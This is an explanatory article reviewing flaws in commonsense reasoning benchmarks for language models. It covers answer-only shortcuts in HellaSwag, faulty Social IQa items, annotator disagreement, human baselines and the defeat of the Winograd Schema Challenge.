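Balepur and colleagues had the models explicitly guess the question from the options and then answer it. Accuracy on ARC and MMLU was about the same as from the options alone. In 11 of 12 cases it was higher than when the models got an unrelated question, so the guessed questions were useful. The researchers then read 50 of the ARC guesses that had led Llama 2 to the correct answer. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the guessed question, and 42% of those 43 guessed questions meant the same as the original.

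So Llama 2 recovered the real question in about 18 of its 50 successes, which is impressive but leaves most of them unexplained. This result also comes from a science exam. The researchers didn't attempt the same analysis on HellaSwag, whose long contexts are hard to interpret. The case for a cruder explanation is stronger there. People wrote all of HellaSwag's correct endings and GPT wrote all the wrong ones, so a model can pick the right ending by recognizing GPT's style.

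Newer models that write out their reasoning before answering don't seem much better than other models at picking the right answer from the options alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) compared models with and without such reasoning in 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Reasoning raised accuracy in 27 of them when the models saw the question, but in only 15 when they didn't. The written reasoning included both superficial tricks and more legitimate strategies.

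### What is wrong with HellaSwag?

Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, checked all 10,042 items in HellaSwag's public validation set. In the revised version of their paper, they used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the flaws. It found language errors in 30.9% of the contexts and in the wrong options of 68.6% of the items. In 85.1% of the items, at least one wrong option was garbled or nonsensical whatever the context.

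These figures depend heavily on who does the labeling. In the first version of the paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found language errors in the wrong options of only 39.4% of the items. Two people who labeled 100 items agreed 73% of the time on language errors in the wrong options, but only 40% of the time on whether a wrong option was implausible, which is worse than chance. The 85.1% is therefore a rough estimate at best. Even so, HellaSwag clearly contains a lot of bad English, as one would expect of text generated by a 2018 language model.

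Bad English in the wrong options makes the right one easier for small models to find. Llama 3.2 1B scored 65% on items with such errors and 62% overall, which implies roughly 55% on items without them. The errors made less difference for Qwen 2.5 32B when it wrote its answers. It scored 93% on items with errors and about 90% on items without them.

Chizhov and colleagues also tested models without the context, and with the context replaced by "Lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin that designers use as filler. On average, 68% of the models' answers stayed the same without the context, and the filler had a similar effect. The researchers concluded that HellaSwag doesn't accurately measure common sense and that people should stop using it in its current state.

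The 68% is less serious than it sounds. Qwen got 70% right without the context and 92% with it, so it must have given the same correct answer to at least 62% of the items (70 + 92 − 100). An unchanged answer also doesn't mean that the model ignored the context, which may have confirmed a good guess. The bigger problem is that Qwen got 70% right without the context, when random guessing would give 25%.

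The first version of the paper offered a cleaned subset called GoldenSwag. To make it, Chizhov and colleagues removed items with language errors, several acceptable answers or options of very different lengths. They also removed items that at least seven of ten models had solved without the context. Only 1,525 items remained. The small models scored below chance on these without the context, but their results had been used to choose the items, so the scores are weak evidence of how a new model would do.

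### How common are shortcuts and bad writing?

In 2026, Balepur and colleagues tried to tell when a model uses a shortcut and when it infers the missing question. Their tool, BenchMarker, has three strong language models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. It flags an item as having a shortcut if the answer is right but the guessed question is wrong. For example, on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, excluding items where the models had worked out the question cut the share of suspicious items from 83% to 6%.

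BenchMarker flagged 23% of Social IQa items and 31% of HellaSwag items. Luck could account for much of this, because a lucky guess also combines a right answer with a wrong question. If three models guess at random among Social IQa's three options and the majority decides, the majority will be right on 26% of items when the guesses are independent and 33% when they are always identical. The 23% for Social IQa is no more than pure guessing would produce. For HellaSwag's four options, the same calculation gives 16% to 25%, so its 31% suggests that some of the shortcuts are real.

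GoldenSwag did no better than the original: 34% of its items were flagged. The cleaning reduced the share of items with more than one correct answer from 18% to 4%, but the share with grammatical mismatches between question and options rose from 68% to 79%. The revised version of Chizhov and colleagues' paper drops GoldenSwag and presents a checking tool called BenCheck instead.

BenchMarker also checks 19 rules that teachers use when they write exams, such as making the question clear and the wrong options plausible. Every HellaSwag item in the sample broke at least two of them. Balepur and colleagues compared the average accuracy of ten language models on flawed and other items:

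| Benchmark | Shortcut flagged | No shortcut flagged | Two or more writing errors | At most one writing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa | 80% | 80% | 79% | 97% |
| HellaSwag | 74% | 79% | 78% | No such items |
| CommonsenseQA | 70% | 78% | 77% | 89% |
| PIQA | 86% | 92% | 90% | 93% |

If shortcuts inflated the scores, models should do better on the flagged items, but they do equally well or worse. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the unflagged items include those whose options make the question obvious, and these are probably easy. The usual worry is that scores are inflated, but writing errors seem to lower them. On Social IQa, models get nearly all the well-written items right, although few of its items are well written. Some mistakes that look like a lack of common sense may come from confusion about what the question means.

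### Have the models seen the answers?

BenchMarker checks for contamination by searching the web for each benchmark item. It found 47% of TruthfulQA's items but almost none of HellaSwag's. HellaSwag may still be contaminated, because its validation items and their answers are in a file that anyone can download, and a search engine may not index the file's contents.

In the 2024 experiments, Balepur and colleagues also tested memorization more directly by giving models the question with four identical copies of the correct answer, with four blank options, or with no options. These versions give no clue to the right letter, so only a model that remembered the item could do well. The models beat the baseline only once, and barely. This rules out widespread memorization of the answer letters, but not of the answers' wording, which would help a model recognize the right ending wherever it appears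 in the list.

Memorizing a test item's wording should help a model less once the item is rephrased. *WinoWhat* tests this by paraphrasing every item in the WinoGrande validation set and labeling each with the kind of common sense it requires. All the models tested did significantly worse on the paraphrases. The researchers searched the models' training data for the original items and found that memorization had little effect on the scores. The models may instead depend on the typical phrasing of Winograd problems, which they could have learned without seeing these particular ones. The paraphrases may also be a little harder to read. Either way, a model that understood the situation should cope with a change of wording, so the drop is a reason to doubt the original scores even if the models hadn't memorized the items.

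### Option order and scoring methods

When a model answers with a letter, the order of the options affects its accuracy, though it shouldn't. Chizhov and colleagues cite an experiment on MMLU in which rearranging the options lowered most models' accuracy by around 10%, and one model's by 27%. In another study they cite, OLMo's score on HellaSwag ranged from 1% to 99% depending on how the instructions were worded. A score of 1% is far worse than guessing, so OLMo had presumably failed to answer in the required form.

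Log-likelihood scoring avoids the problem with order because the model processes each option separately. But it tends to favor longer options, even after the usual correction for length. The later words of a text are easier to predict than the first ones, which raises a longer option's average probability per word. Llama 3.2 1B got 72% of HellaSwag items right when the correct ending was the longest, and 59% when a wrong ending was the longest.

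The two methods can also disagree about which model is better:

| Model | Log-likelihood | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84% | 92% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 87% | 86% |

OLMo leads by three points with one method and trails by six with the other. Qwen probably gains from seeing all the options together because it can then choose the least bad one, which is a real skill but closer to exam technique than to common sense. On items where Claude had judged every option implausible, its score rose from 70% to 83%.

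### Can shortcuts explain a score of 92%?

Defenders of these benchmarks can reply that a shortcut which works on some items can't produce a nearly perfect score. For HellaSwag it's possible to check this, because Chizhov and colleagues report how often each model was right with the context, without it, or both. The last column below takes the items that a model got wrong without the context and gives the share that it got right with it:

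| Model and method | Right without context | Right with context | Wrong items that the context fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, log-likelihood | 47% | 62% | 19 of 53, or 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, log-likelihood | 62% | 84% | 24 of 38, or 63% |
| OLMo 2 32B, log-likelihood | 65% | 87% | 23 of 35, or 66% |
| OLMo 2 32B, written answer | 50% | 86% | 41 of 50, or 82% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, written answer | 70% | 92% | 25 of 30, or 83% |

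The large models don't rely only on artifacts in the answer options. When Qwen writes its answers, it gets 70% of the items right from the options alone and needs the context to do better. Given the context, it correctly answered 83% of the items it had got wrong from the options alone.

The reply is much weaker for the small model. Adding the context fixed only 36% of Llama's errors, not far above the 25% that guessing again at random among the four options would fix. Most of Llama's 62% could come from the endings alone. This is a problem because researchers most often use HellaSwag's format and log-likelihood scoring to test small models.

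Reading the context raises Qwen's HellaSwag score from 70% to 92%, so only 22 of the 67 points between guessing and its full score test any connection between situation and ending. A model can also use the context without understanding it. With the context in view, BERT lost less than ten points on SWAG when the words of every ending were in random order, so a model can get many answers right by matching the topic of an ending to the topic of its context. Qwen may do something much better than that, but we can't tell from its HellaSwag score.

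## Who decides which answer is correct?

Every accuracy figure so far depends on the answer key being right. That is safe to assume in arithmetic, but everyday questions often have several reasonable answers, and a multiple-choice item has only one marked correct. In one Social IQa item, Ash redeemed themselves after retaking the test they failed. The question is how Ash will feel as a result, and the options are "relieved", "accomplished" and "proud".

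Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Threading the Needle*, gave this item to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Its reasoning treated both "relieved" and "accomplished" as possible, because passing would end Ash's worry and the effort of retaking the test would bring a sense of achievement. It chose "accomplished". Someone who passes a test on the second attempt could easily feel all three of the emotions offered as answers, so nothing in the context shows which one the key counts as correct.

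For items like this, the gold label depends partly on who happened to vote. Suppose 50% of all crowdworkers would choose "relieved", 30% "accomplished" and 20% "proud". If three of them vote and the builders discard items without a majority, "relieved" becomes the gold label in 61% of the remaining cases. In the other 39%, the gold label is a less popular answer. With five voters, that share would still be 31%. Social IQa's builders repeated the vote for the development and test sets, which reduces this problem but can't give such a question a single right answer.

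### Rating the options one at a time

In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024), Palta, Balepur and colleagues studied how common such items are, using 125 items from Social IQa and 125 from CommonsenseQA. Five people rated each answer option by itself on a scale from 1 to 5, giving 5,000 ratings for 1,000 options. An option's plausibility score is the average of its five ratings.

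In 56 of the 250 items (22.4%), the option with the highest plausibility score wasn't the gold label. Among these items, the researchers often found ambiguous questions and options that didn't fit the question. People agreed less about the best answer when the top two options had similar scores. Language models had low accuracy on the 56 items, and their performance varied a lot.

This doesn't mean that 22.4% of the gold labels are wrong. Palta and colleagues also had people choose the best answer with all the options in view, and the majority matched the key on more than 87% of the items. So for about two dozen items, the majority chose the gold label even though another option had a higher plausibility score. Each score is an average of five ratings, so one person giving a 4 instead of a 5 lowers it by 0.2, which can change which of two similarly plausible options scores higher. Rating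 also differs from choosing, because someone could reasonably give "relieved", "accomplished" and "proud" a 5 each but can choose only one.

### How many Social IQa items are faulty?

Other researchers had already complained about Social IQa. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models (2023)*, which presents a competing test of social reasoning, describes its questions as noisy, with very ambiguous answers. Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025), in *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, checked this by going through all 1,954 items in the development set. Two researchers reviewed each item, under the supervision of a third. They found 576 faulty items, or 29.5%:

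- 361 had problems of meaning, such as confusion about who did what, events in an impossible order, or a question so vague that several answers worked equally well.
- 130 had answers that didn't reflect how people normally behave or feel, or that sounded unnatural.
- 85 had formal defects, such as duplicated items, repeated options and broken grammar.

They then compared five language models' scores on the full set and on the 1,378 remaining items. The last column below is calculated from the other two and could be off by up to three points because the published scores are rounded.

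| Model | All items | Clean items | Faulty items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 56% | 63% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 80% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 79% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 90% | 59% |
| o1 | 80% | 92% | 51% |

Removing the faulty items raised every score by 7 to 12 points. o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, made about 70% of its errors on faulty items. BenchMarker similarly found that models do much better on the well-written Social IQa items.

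Some of the increase in scores may come from how Mousavi and colleagues found the faults. They treated surprising model answers as a hint that an item might be flawed. If this made them look harder at items that models had got wrong, scores would rise after cleaning even if those items were no more flawed than the rest. They may also have removed some items that were difficult but fair.

They don't interpret the higher scores as a sign of better reasoning. To test how stable the scores were, they had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each clean item and checked a random 15% by hand. Every model's score changed noticeably between versions. Removing the faulty items therefore shows that the original scores understated how often models choose the sensible answer, but it doesn't show how the models arrive at it.

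Generating items by program doesn't prevent errors either. The same researchers checked ToMi, which uses templates to produce stories about people moving objects while others are away. The answer key was wrong for 50 of 600 questions. The scoring was also too strict, since about 30% of the answers marked wrong were correct but less precise, such as the room instead of the container in it. Correcting the labels and the scoring raised GPT-4's score from 70% to 85%.

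### Disagreement about simple sentences

People disagree even about very short statements. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, collected new judgments for ComVE, a benchmark in which a system has to pick the more plausible sentence from a pair such as "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple". They showed 2,000 of these sentences to crowdworkers one at a time, and five workers judged whether each was plausible.

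All five people agreed on 1,249 sentences, four agreed on 497, and the remaining 254 split three to two. People disagreed, for example, about "A dog plays volleyball." Some considered it implausible, while others probably thought of a dog that joins in when its owners play.

The workers judged each sentence alone, which is harder than comparing the two sentences in a pair, as ComVE requires. For example, a dog playing volleyball is clearly more plausible than a cloud playing volleyball, even if it is hard to say whether a dog could play. The 254 split votes therefore don't show that 12.7% of ComVE's original items are ambiguous.

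The answer format also affects how much people disagree. In a second experiment, six people answered questions about everyday topics such as camping and dental cleaning. They rated how well each option fit on a four-point scale, and also judged the same content as true or false. For the questions about bad weather, a measure of how much the raters differed in overall generosity fell from 0.162 with the scale to 0.051 with true or false. It also fell in two of the other three topics and rose slightly in the third. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from people using a scale differently, and is weak evidence about their common sense.

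Kejriwal and colleagues also tested ChatGPT on 100 sentences from each group. They scored it once against the new majority judgments and once against ComVE's original key:

| How the five workers voted | Score against new majority | Score against original key |
|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 95% | 95% |
| Four to one | 90% | 86% |
| Three to two | 70% | 76% |

ChatGPT did worst where people disagreed most. Scoring it against the new majority answers instead of the original key changed its score by up to six points within a group, but the differences nearly canceled out overall. Weighting the three groups by their actual sizes gives 90.6% against the new majority and 90.4% against the original key.

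### The highest score a sound reasoner can expect

An answer key with errors limits how well a system can do by reasoning correctly. If the key marks the wrong option, a sound reasoner loses the point. If two options are equally good, it will match the key about half the time. Its expected score is therefore:

ceiling = 1 − *w* − *a* / 2

Here *w* is the share of items with a wrong gold label, and *a* is the share with two equally good answers. If 5% of the labels are wrong and 10% of the items have two good answers, the ceiling is 90%. In ToMi's original answer key, the 50 wrong labels alone lower the ceiling to 91.7%.

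Many of the faulty items in Social IQa still have one option that is better than the others, which is why GPT-4 got 59% of the faulty items right when guessing would give 33%. Subtracting all the faulty items from 100% would therefore set the ceiling too low, at 70.5%, which GPT-4 had already passed by more than ten points. A sound reasoner who got every clean item right and 50% to 60% of the faulty ones would score between 85% and 88% on the full development set. This is a rough estimate, because nobody knows how often a sound reasoner would match the answer key on the faulty items. But it is close to the human baseline of 86.9%, so the people who fell short of 100% may have been reasoning about as well as the key allowed.

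If the estimated ceiling is right, a score well above it would have to come from something other than sound reasoning about the situation. The model could have seen the answers during training, or learned from fine-tuning which option the question writers tend to treat as correct. It could also be very good at predicting which of two reasonable answers most crowdworkers prefer. That is knowledge about people, but it is closer to predicting survey results than to working out how Ash feels. Alternatively, the estimated ceiling may be too low because the auditors counted too many items as faulty. One way to tell these explanations apart would be to check the model's answers on the items with wrong or arbitrary labels. If it matches the key on nearly all of them, it is probably using information that isn't in the question.

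### What a human baseline is worth

The human baseline for Social IQa's test set is 84.4%, based on 900 items. The usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.844 × 0.156 / 900) ≈ 0.024

This means 2.4 points either way, so people might score anywhere from 82.0% to 86.8% on the full range of similar items. A model that scores 86% hasn't clearly beaten them. The formula accounts only for chance in which items the researchers picked, not for differences between workers.

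Whether researchers count individual answers or majority votes can matter much more. If five people each matched the answer key 84.4% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would match it 97% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller, because people often disagree with the key on the same badly written items. Still, the gain is one reason not to compare the individual baseline for Social IQa directly with the majority-vote baselines for ART, PIQA and CommonsenseQA.

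People and models also need to take the test under the same conditions. *In Case You Missed It (2024)* points out that strong models scored about 30% worse than people on Social IQa when they were shown each option separately, while people saw all the options together. Showing the models all the options together improved their results by up to 24% and largely closed the gap. Researchers had cited that gap as evidence that language models might lack social intelligence.

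The same problem arises when researchers clean a benchmark but keep the old human score. Mousavi and colleagues describe o1's 92% on the clean items as better than human accuracy, but the human score of 87% comes from a set that includes the faulty items. People would presumably do better on the clean items too. If they got 70% of the faulty items right, they must have got about 94% of the others right, slightly more than o1.

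Comparing people with an answer key that other people produced is also circular. Calling a worker wrong for disagreeing with the majority about Ash assumes that there was a right answer. Kejriwal and colleagues argue that it is more appropriate to say that human judgment varies on such items.

### Common sense as agreement with other people

Better writing and checking could remove many of these faults, but Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) raise a deeper objection in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. They argue that people honestly disagree about what is obvious, so some questions have no correct answer. They propose treating common sense as agreement with a community instead of with an answer key.

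Researchers used a collection of 4,407 short statements, such as "A ball is round." In September 2022, each of 2,046 people judged 50 of the statements, which gave about 23 judgments per statement. People were asked whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most other people would. The researchers later asked 35 language models the same two questions.

Each person or model gets two scores. Consensus is how often their own opinion matches the majority's, and awareness is how often they correctly predict the majority's opinion. The overall score, which the researchers call commonsensicality, is the geometric mean of the two:

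commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

For example, a person who agrees with the majority on 40 of 50 statements and correctly predicts the majority's opinion on 45 has a consensus of 80%, an awareness of 90% and a commonsensicality of 85%. Someone with unusual opinions can partly offset a low consensus score by recognizing that most people disagree with them.

The median person scored 79.4%. In comparisons of each model with each person on the same 50 statements, 25 of the 35 models scored below the human median. The highest-ranked model, Mixtral-8x22B from the French company Mistral, beat 64.5% of people, while Claude 3 Opus beat about a third. Flan-T5-XXL, a fairly small Google model from 2022, did about as well as GPT-4.

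The researchers also gave every statement a score, to see whether people and models agree on which statements are common sense. If *d* is the share of people who agree with a statement and *a* is the share who correctly predict the majority's view, then:

statement score = √(2 × |*d* − 0.5| × *a*)

A statement scores 0% if people split evenly on it. It scores 100% if everyone agrees with it and expects others to agree. "Experience is imperative to run a country" scored 83%, because 19 of 22 people agreed with it and 21 expected others to. For models, the researchers used the probability of answering "yes" in place of the share of people who did.

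The researchers used correlation to measure how closely the two sets of scores matched, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship. The best model reached 0.43. When the researchers split the people at random into two halves, the halves correlated at 0.60. So people agreed only moderately on which statements are common sense, and the models matched people less closely than the two halves matched each other. A model that captured the whole group's views could score above 0.60, though, because much of the mismatch between the halves came from having only 11 or 12 judgments per statement in each half.

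### Is it still common sense if people disagree?

The choice of statements probably exaggerates how much people differ about everyday matters. According to Nguyen and colleagues, 709 of the statements are aphorisms, 668 come from political campaign emails and 290 from the news. Together, these make up 38% of the collection. Twelve of 21 people agreed with the aphorism "Eighty percent of success is showing up", which few benchmark builders would put in a test with one correct answer.

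People agreed more about facts than opinions, and more about the physical world than about social life. Nearly all the models also scored higher when the researchers counted only factual or physical statements. The objection is therefore stronger against Social IQa, which asks about feelings and wishes, than against PIQA, where one of the two methods offered usually fails. The collection is related to the benchmarks, though, because 1,278 of its statements come from ConceptNet and ATOMIC, the databases behind CommonsenseQA and Social IQa.

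It's also unclear how well a low score reflects a model's common sense. When 12 of 21 people agree with a statement, most people in a different group could easily have disagreed with it, yet anyone who disagrees with the 12 loses the point. The researchers note that people may have an advantage because their own votes count toward the majority, but a calculation that accounted for this gave similar results.

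The models' scores didn't correlate significantly with how much users prefer them in side-by-side conversations. Common sense and popularity may be separate qualities, or agreeing with a majority about aphorisms and campaign slogans may have little to do with being useful.

The 35 models date from October 2022 to June 2024, except for GPT-5, which is from August 2025. Since GPT-5 normally reasons before answering, the researchers told it to leave out any explanation. Within a family of models, a tenfold increase in size came with an average gain of 8.6 points. Larger models may therefore do better, but the study can't show how the models of 2026 compare with people.

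### Does the right answer depend on the group?

"Most people" in these studies usually means most of the crowdworkers on one platform. All but ten of the 2,141 people Nguyen and colleagues first recruited were in the United States, and about 80% of those they kept were white. When someone arrives at a friend's house for dinner, taking off their shoes is the obvious next step in Japan, but not in many American homes. An answer key based on American votes would count the Japanese answer as an error, even from someone who knows how guests behave in Japan.

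Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, tested whether groups of people differ in their answers to a version of CommonsenseQA. They recruited 300 people in six groups, combining two age ranges with three ethnicities (Black, Latino and white), and gave each group the same 500 questions. They then measured how well 16 language models matched each group's answers, both on these questions and on two datasets for judging whether a text is positive or negative.

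The models matched the six groups more evenly on the commonsense questions than on the other two datasets. This suggests that age and ethnicity made little difference to the answers, although a model could match two groups equally well by agreeing with them on different questions. The groups differed more in their reasons. Participants marked the words in each question that led them to their answer, and across the three datasets the words the models relied on best matched those marked by older and white participants.

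This is some evidence that CommonsenseQA's answers hold across these groups, but it doesn't establish that they hold for people in different countries. Each group gave only one answer per question, and 75% of the participants said they spoke English very well. CommonsenseQA also has many questions about where things are, and the answers to these probably vary less than answers to questions about manners.

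Changing the annotators can also change the ranking of answers. Chen and colleagues compared four groups' judgments of the same 15 entailment items. The groups gave exactly the same distribution of answers in only 2.2% of comparisons and the same ranking in 43.3%. Chen and colleagues conclude that rankings are more stable than exact percentages, but the ranking still differed in more than half of the comparisons. The sample is very small, and entailment is a different task from commonsense question answering.

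### Are majority labels good enough for comparing models?

Researchers often use these benchmarks only to find out which of two models is better. An imperfect key can still work for this if its errors affect all models in the same way. Suppose that a random share *e* of the labels in a two-option test is wrong. A model that picks the truly better answer with probability *p* will then have an expected score of:

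observed score = *e* + (1 − 2*e*) × *p*

If 10% of labels are wrong, models that should score 90% and 80% would score 82% and 74%. The gap shrinks from ten points to eight, but the better model still ranks higher. Correcting ToMi's labels and scoring raised the five models' scores by between 6 and 22 points without changing their order. ChatGPT's nearly identical overall scores under two ComVE answer keys also support the view that a benchmark can rank models correctly despite some wrong labels.

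An answer key with errors is less reliable for ranking models whose scores are close. On the full Social IQa set, GPT-4 led o1 by one point, and on the clean items o1 led by two. The first difference is well within the margin of error and the second is about at its edge, so this isn't firm evidence that removing the faulty items changed which model was truly ahead. But the errors clearly affected the two models differently, because o1 scored about eight points lower than GPT-4 on the faulty items. GPT-4 may have been better at guessing which flawed answer the crowdworkers had chosen.

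Kejriwal and colleagues warn that a difference of 3 to 5 points between models' scores may reflect variation between the people who made the answer key. A standard significance test doesn't account for this variation because it treats the key as fixed. They note that several models near the top of one commonsense leaderboard were less than a point apart. They recommend that benchmark builders publish every worker's answer along with the final labels, so that other researchers can check whether a model keeps its lead when the answers are combined differently. Researchers could also use those answers to score models against the full range of human opinion.

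Even a perfect answer key might not make a benchmark better for choosing models. Gevers and Daelemans found that repairing a benchmark doesn't necessarily make its scores more informative about other tasks. But a claim that a model has reached human-level common sense depends on its absolute score rather than on how it compares with other models, so it matters a great deal how many labels are wrong and whom the researchers asked for the answers.

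## What did high scores lead researchers to conclude about machine understanding?

The clearest case is the Winograd Schema Challenge. Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern stated in advance that a high score would be evidence of thinking. After programs achieved one, Davis and Morgenstern co-wrote a paper explaining why it wasn't.

### A test without conversation

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test. Two of his complaints about the Turing test were that a machine has to lie to pass, for example when a judge asks how tall it is, and that free conversation makes it easy to dodge questions. Levesque and colleagues gave the example of ELIZA, a 1960s program that convinced some people they were talking to a psychiatrist, partly because a psychiatrist can say little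 beyond encouraging the patient to go on. According to the website Commonsense Reasoning, interest in alternatives grew in 2014, when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled 30% of judges into thinking it was human.

A program answering a Winograd schema must choose between two answers, so it can't avoid the question with small talk. In the best-known example, a trophy won't fit into a suitcase because "it's too big", and the program must decide whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. The answer is the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it the suitcase. A test uses only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A rule that ignores the changed word, such as "pick whatever the sentence mentioned last", gives the same answer for both versions, so it is right half the time.

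A program could still exploit the changed word. Levesque and colleagues therefore ruled out pairs like "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant/carcinogenic", since only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic. They also ruled out a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because it was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. They wanted the schemas to be "Google-proof", meaning no obvious statistical test on a large collection of text would reliably solve them.

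The schemas are named after Terry Winograd, who used one in his 1972 thesis. In his example, the town councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they "feared" violence or because they "advocated" violence, and the choice of verb changes who "they" are. Levesque and colleagues thought it wildly implausible that a program could work out who "they" are from statistics about the two verbs. A reader has to know why a council might refuse a permit, and using such background knowledge is what people informally call thinking.

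"The Winograd Schema Challenge" presents the strong claim that anything that correctly answers a series of Winograd schema questions is almost certainly thinking in the full sense. The paper adopts a weaker claim, that anything that does so is almost certainly behaving in a way that we would say shows thinking in people.

The test's designers expected the winner to be a program with explicitly stored knowledge, but said that if statistical methods worked better, "so be it". They added that a system using only statistics, without world knowledge or anything like reasoning, would go against the spirit of the test. A win by a statistical system would therefore be hard to interpret, because the test was supposed to show whether a system had world knowledge.

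### From guessing to 90% in three years

The only competition, held in 2016, tested six systems on 60 pronoun questions, mostly taken from published writing. The best system scored 58%, which on 60 questions isn't clearly better than guessing. Most of the other systems contained only the knowledge needed for examples that the organizers had already published.

The first score above chance on the original schemas was 57.1%, in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). In May 2019, a team led by Vid Kocijan reached 72.5% by training a language model further on similar sentences. That November, Sakaguchi and colleagues reported 90.1% after fine-tuning RoBERTa on WinoGrande.

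Simple word associations are enough to answer only 13.5% of the sentences, like the one about removing a fallen tree, so they can't explain a score of 90%. A program that got all of those right and guessed the rest would score about 57%, almost exactly the 2018 result.

Less obvious clues may have contributed more. *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, a Science News article by Ananya, describes a 2021 experiment in which Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave RoBERTa nonsensical versions of the sentences. People wouldn't be expected to find the right answers, but RoBERTa got at least 60% right. It had scored a little over 80% on the real sentences in some setups. So clues that don't depend on the sentence making sense could account for about a third of its advantage over guessing, possibly more.

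### What the challenge's authors concluded

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) judged the challenge against its original goals and found that it was easy for people and easy to score, but wasn't an adequate test of commonsense reasoning. Kocijan's co-authors included Marcus, as well as Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped design the challenge.

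People seem to use knowledge of containers to work out what was too big, so the designers had assumed that a machine would have to do the same. The paper attributes the failure partly to this assumption, which the designers now considered a mistake because a language model trained on enough text could get the pronoun right in some other way.

They also thought the schemas covered too little. Only one is about what one person knows about another's beliefs, and hardly any involve crafts or farming. Every schema names both candidates for the pronoun, although ordinary pronouns often refer to something unnamed. In "I went to the hospital but they sent me home", "they" refers to the staff, who haven't been mentioned. Davis had written most of the schemas himself, at about three an hour, and the rules were too restrictive for him to choose an area of knowledge and write schemas to cover it.

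Kocijan and colleagues' strongest argument is that commonsense knowledge should be useful for many tasks. If an object doesn't fit in a container, it won't fit in a smaller one either. A person can use this fact to interpret the trophy sentence, follow a film in which someone packs a box, or plan how to load a van. A model fine-tuned to work out what pronouns refer to may be able to use it only for that task. They therefore wrote that solving the trophy sentence was "not even guaranteed to be progress toward reliably solving the larger problem".

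Their argument is weaker for models trained only on general text. They acknowledge that Elazar's experiments focused on fine-tuned systems and don't cover these models' later successes. They also think it possible, "perhaps even likely", that large language models would solve schemas about subjects missing from the collection. Some of their evidence that common sense remained unsolved is now several years old, since it came from mistakes made by the chatbots, speech transcription and vision systems of the time.

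### Scores on four later benchmarks

Fine-tuned models made similar progress on Social IQa, HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande. Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) set records on all four in *UNICORN on RAINBOW*. They took the largest version of T5, a Google language model with 11 billion adjustable parameters, and trained it on these four benchmarks together with ART and Cosmos QA, a reading test. For most of the benchmarks, they then trained it further on that benchmark alone. They called the result UNICORN.

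General-purpose models caught up without this kind of training. The table gives scores from 2019 on. The GPT-3 and GPT-4 figures for HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande come from OpenAI's own reports on those models.

| Model | How testers used it | Social IQa | HellaSwag | PIQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT or RoBERTa, 2019 | Fine-tuned | 64.5% | 47.3% | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Few-shot | 55% | 79.3% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
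| UNICORN, 2021 | Fine-tuned | 83.2% | 93.9% | 90.1% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Zero-shot on Social IQa, few-shot on the others | 79.3% | 95.3% | Not reported | 87.5% |
| o1, tested in 2025 | Not fine-tuned | 80% | – | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, tested in 2025 | Not fine-tuned | – | 92% | – | – |
| Small open models, tested in 2026 | Not fine-tuned | – | – | 76–82% | 61–71% |
| People | – | 84.4% | 95.6% | 94.9% | 94.0% |

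GPT-4 matched people on HellaSwag but was more than six points behind them on WinoGrande. The WinoGrande score is over three years old, so it is weak evidence of what the best models of 2026 could do.

On Social IQa, neither GPT-4 nor o1 reached UNICORN's score, although both are far more capable in general. The comparison isn't exact, because UNICORN answered the hidden test questions and the newer models the public ones. Fine-tuning can also teach a model which of two reasonable answers the crowdworkers tended to prefer, and a general model has had less opportunity to learn this.

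UNICORN's records are weak evidence that Lourie and colleagues had found a general way to teach common sense, because most of its success probably came from its size. In their experiments with a smaller T5 of 770 million parameters, training on the other five benchmarks raised the score on the sixth by only 0.2 to 2.0 points. UNICORN outscored this smaller model by about 8 to 11 points.

The gains may be small because each benchmark has so many training questions of its own that the others add little, so they don't prove that the benchmarks have little in common. Training on related benchmarks helped more when questions were scarce. With it, the model needed only about 5,000 CommonsenseQA training questions to match the score it otherwise reached with about 10,000. Lourie and colleagues also noted that language models, including GPT-3, still made "surprisingly silly" mistakes.

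### The case against GPT-3's social intelligence

Researchers have also drawn conclusions from low scores. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap and colleagues, 2022) used Social IQa to argue that GPT-3 lacked social intelligence. Even when given 35 solved examples, GPT-3 scored 55%, more than 30 points below people. It scored 5 to 15 points higher on questions about the main character than on questions about others. In one question, Aubrey babysits Tracy's children to earn extra money. GPT-3 predicted that Tracy would want to save up for a vacation, which is what Aubrey would want.

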